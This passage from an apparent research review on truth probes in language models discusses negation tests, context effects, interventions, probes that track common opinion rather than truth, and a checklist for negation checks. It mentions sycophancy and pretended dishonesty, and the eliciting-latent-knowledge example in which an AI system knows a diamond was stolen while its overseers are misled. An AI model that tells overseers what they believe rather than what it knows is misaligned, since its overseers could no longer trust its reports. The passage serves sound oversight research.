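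Negation did not reduce the performance of the more flexible, non-linear probe. Haller and colleagues infer that the representation is robust to negation and that the earlier failures came from how researchers trained their probes. But they retrained the probe on negated statements, so its success, like that of Laubrock's perfect probes, does not show that affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction. Even if they do, probes in the same model failed more often after typos and translation, so robustness to negation does not imply robustness to wording in general.

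A probe may detect what follows from the prompt instead of what the model has stored, and a negation check on isolated sentences would not reveal this. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related sentences before a statement, including supporting, contradicting and negated ones, and measured how a probe's readings changed. A change makes sense when an earlier sentence is relevant, but the readings often changed after contexts that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for an earlier sentence along the truth direction, and their results suggest that such directions help carry information from the context into the judgment of a later statement.

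### Whether the model uses the representation

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a person leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could shift a model's activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief.

This condition is easier to test in Othello, where the board determines which moves are legal. A belief doesn't determine an answer in the same way. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform someone or to deceive them, but it would write different things in each case.

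Interventions such as Marks and Tegmark's have shown that some truth directions influence a model's true-or-false judgments, but the most general direction may not be the most influential. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Shifting along directions specific to one subject increased the correct answer's advantage by 0.05 on average, while shifting along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions. Still, the results raise the possibility that researchers can use a direction to detect truth across subjects even if it isn't the one the model uses to answer.

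### Whether larger models deserve more trust

The argument for relying more on belief readings as models grow is that truth directions seem to become more general, as they did across the Llama models that Bao and colleagues tested. If this continues, a probe trained on ordinary facts should work on more kinds of statements, including some that researchers cannot check. The improvement in forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo to the best models of 2026 also supports this argument.

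However, Ying and colleagues found the failures on sycophancy and pretended dishonesty in a 70-billion-parameter model, and a model of the same size did worst in Haller and colleagues' test. Better handling of negation therefore does not ensure that the other conditions are met. Even a reading that met all four conditions on every available test might not reflect what the model knows.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent that the diamond is gone, while anyone watching the screen thinks it is safe. Developers might train a second system to answer questions using the first one's internal state,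 with people supplying the correct answers from what they see on the screen. The second system could fit these training examples equally well by learning to report what the first one represents or by learning to predict what a person watching would believe.

The same ambiguity affects truth probes. The table shows hypothetical readings from three probes, assuming that most people falsely believe bats are blind.

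| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for common opinion | Probe for association |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A robin is not a bird | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bats are blind | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bats are not blind | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The probe for association fails the sum test, because its readings for each pair add up to 1.9 instead of 1. The probe for common opinion passes the sum test on both pairs and fails only on accuracy, which researchers can check because biologists know that bats can see. A probe for what biologists believe would also pass the accuracy test. On questions that nobody can answer, researchers have no labels to distinguish what the model represents as true from what an expert would believe.

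More demanding coherence checks may help a little. Li and colleagues explain that support theory, a psychological theory of human judgment, predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite sum to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities sum to more than 1. A probe that reproduced ordinary human judgments might therefore pass a negation check but fail a check with three possibilities. The second check would still not detect a probe that reproduced the opinions of a careful expert whose probabilities are coherent.

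It is unclear how often probes track opinion rather than truth. Farquhar and colleagues' probes followed the opinion of a character in the prompt, but von Klinski and colleagues' new probe could separate the truth from a role-played character's beliefs. Scale may make the problem harder, because a larger model probably contains more information that people cannot check and is also better at predicting what people think. A probe that tracks human opinion would then become more accurate on the available tests, even as the cases those tests leave out became more important.

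### What to include in a negation check

A useful check on a truth probe would include the following.

1. **Transfer in both directions.** Researchers should train the probe on affirmative statements and test it on negated ones, then do the reverse, at every layer. They should report AUROC along with accuracy at a fixed cut-off.
2. **Varied negation.** The test should include prefixes, double negations and sentences in which "not" applies to only one part, on topics absent from the probe's training data. Invented words are useful when the prompt supplies facts about them.
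3. **Conflicts with association and opinion.** Some affirmative statements should sound right and be false, and others should sound wrong and be true. The set should include common misconceptions.
4. **More than two possibilities.** Readings for three exclusive options should sum to 1, and readings for "not X" and "Y or Z" should agree. Accuracy matters here as well, because uninformative readings can satisfy these rules.
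5. **Paraphrases and translations.** If a harmless rewording changes the readings as much as negation disturbs the sum, the fault may lie in sensitivity to wording.
6. **An intervention on a later task.** Changing the representation should change answers that depend on the fact, beyond the model's verdict on the statement itself.

A probe that passed would be a much better candidate for reading beliefs than the early ones, which often failed the first item. Passing would not show that the belief is true, since a model trained on false documents may hold a false claim coherently and use it in other tasks. It also would not show that the probe is reliable in settings unlike those tested, such as a conversation in which the model has a reason to please the user. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about consistency checks in general: a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong,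 but finding no violations does not justify absolute trust. For claims that no person can verify, even a perfect result would not show whether the probe reads what the model knows or what a well-informed person would think.
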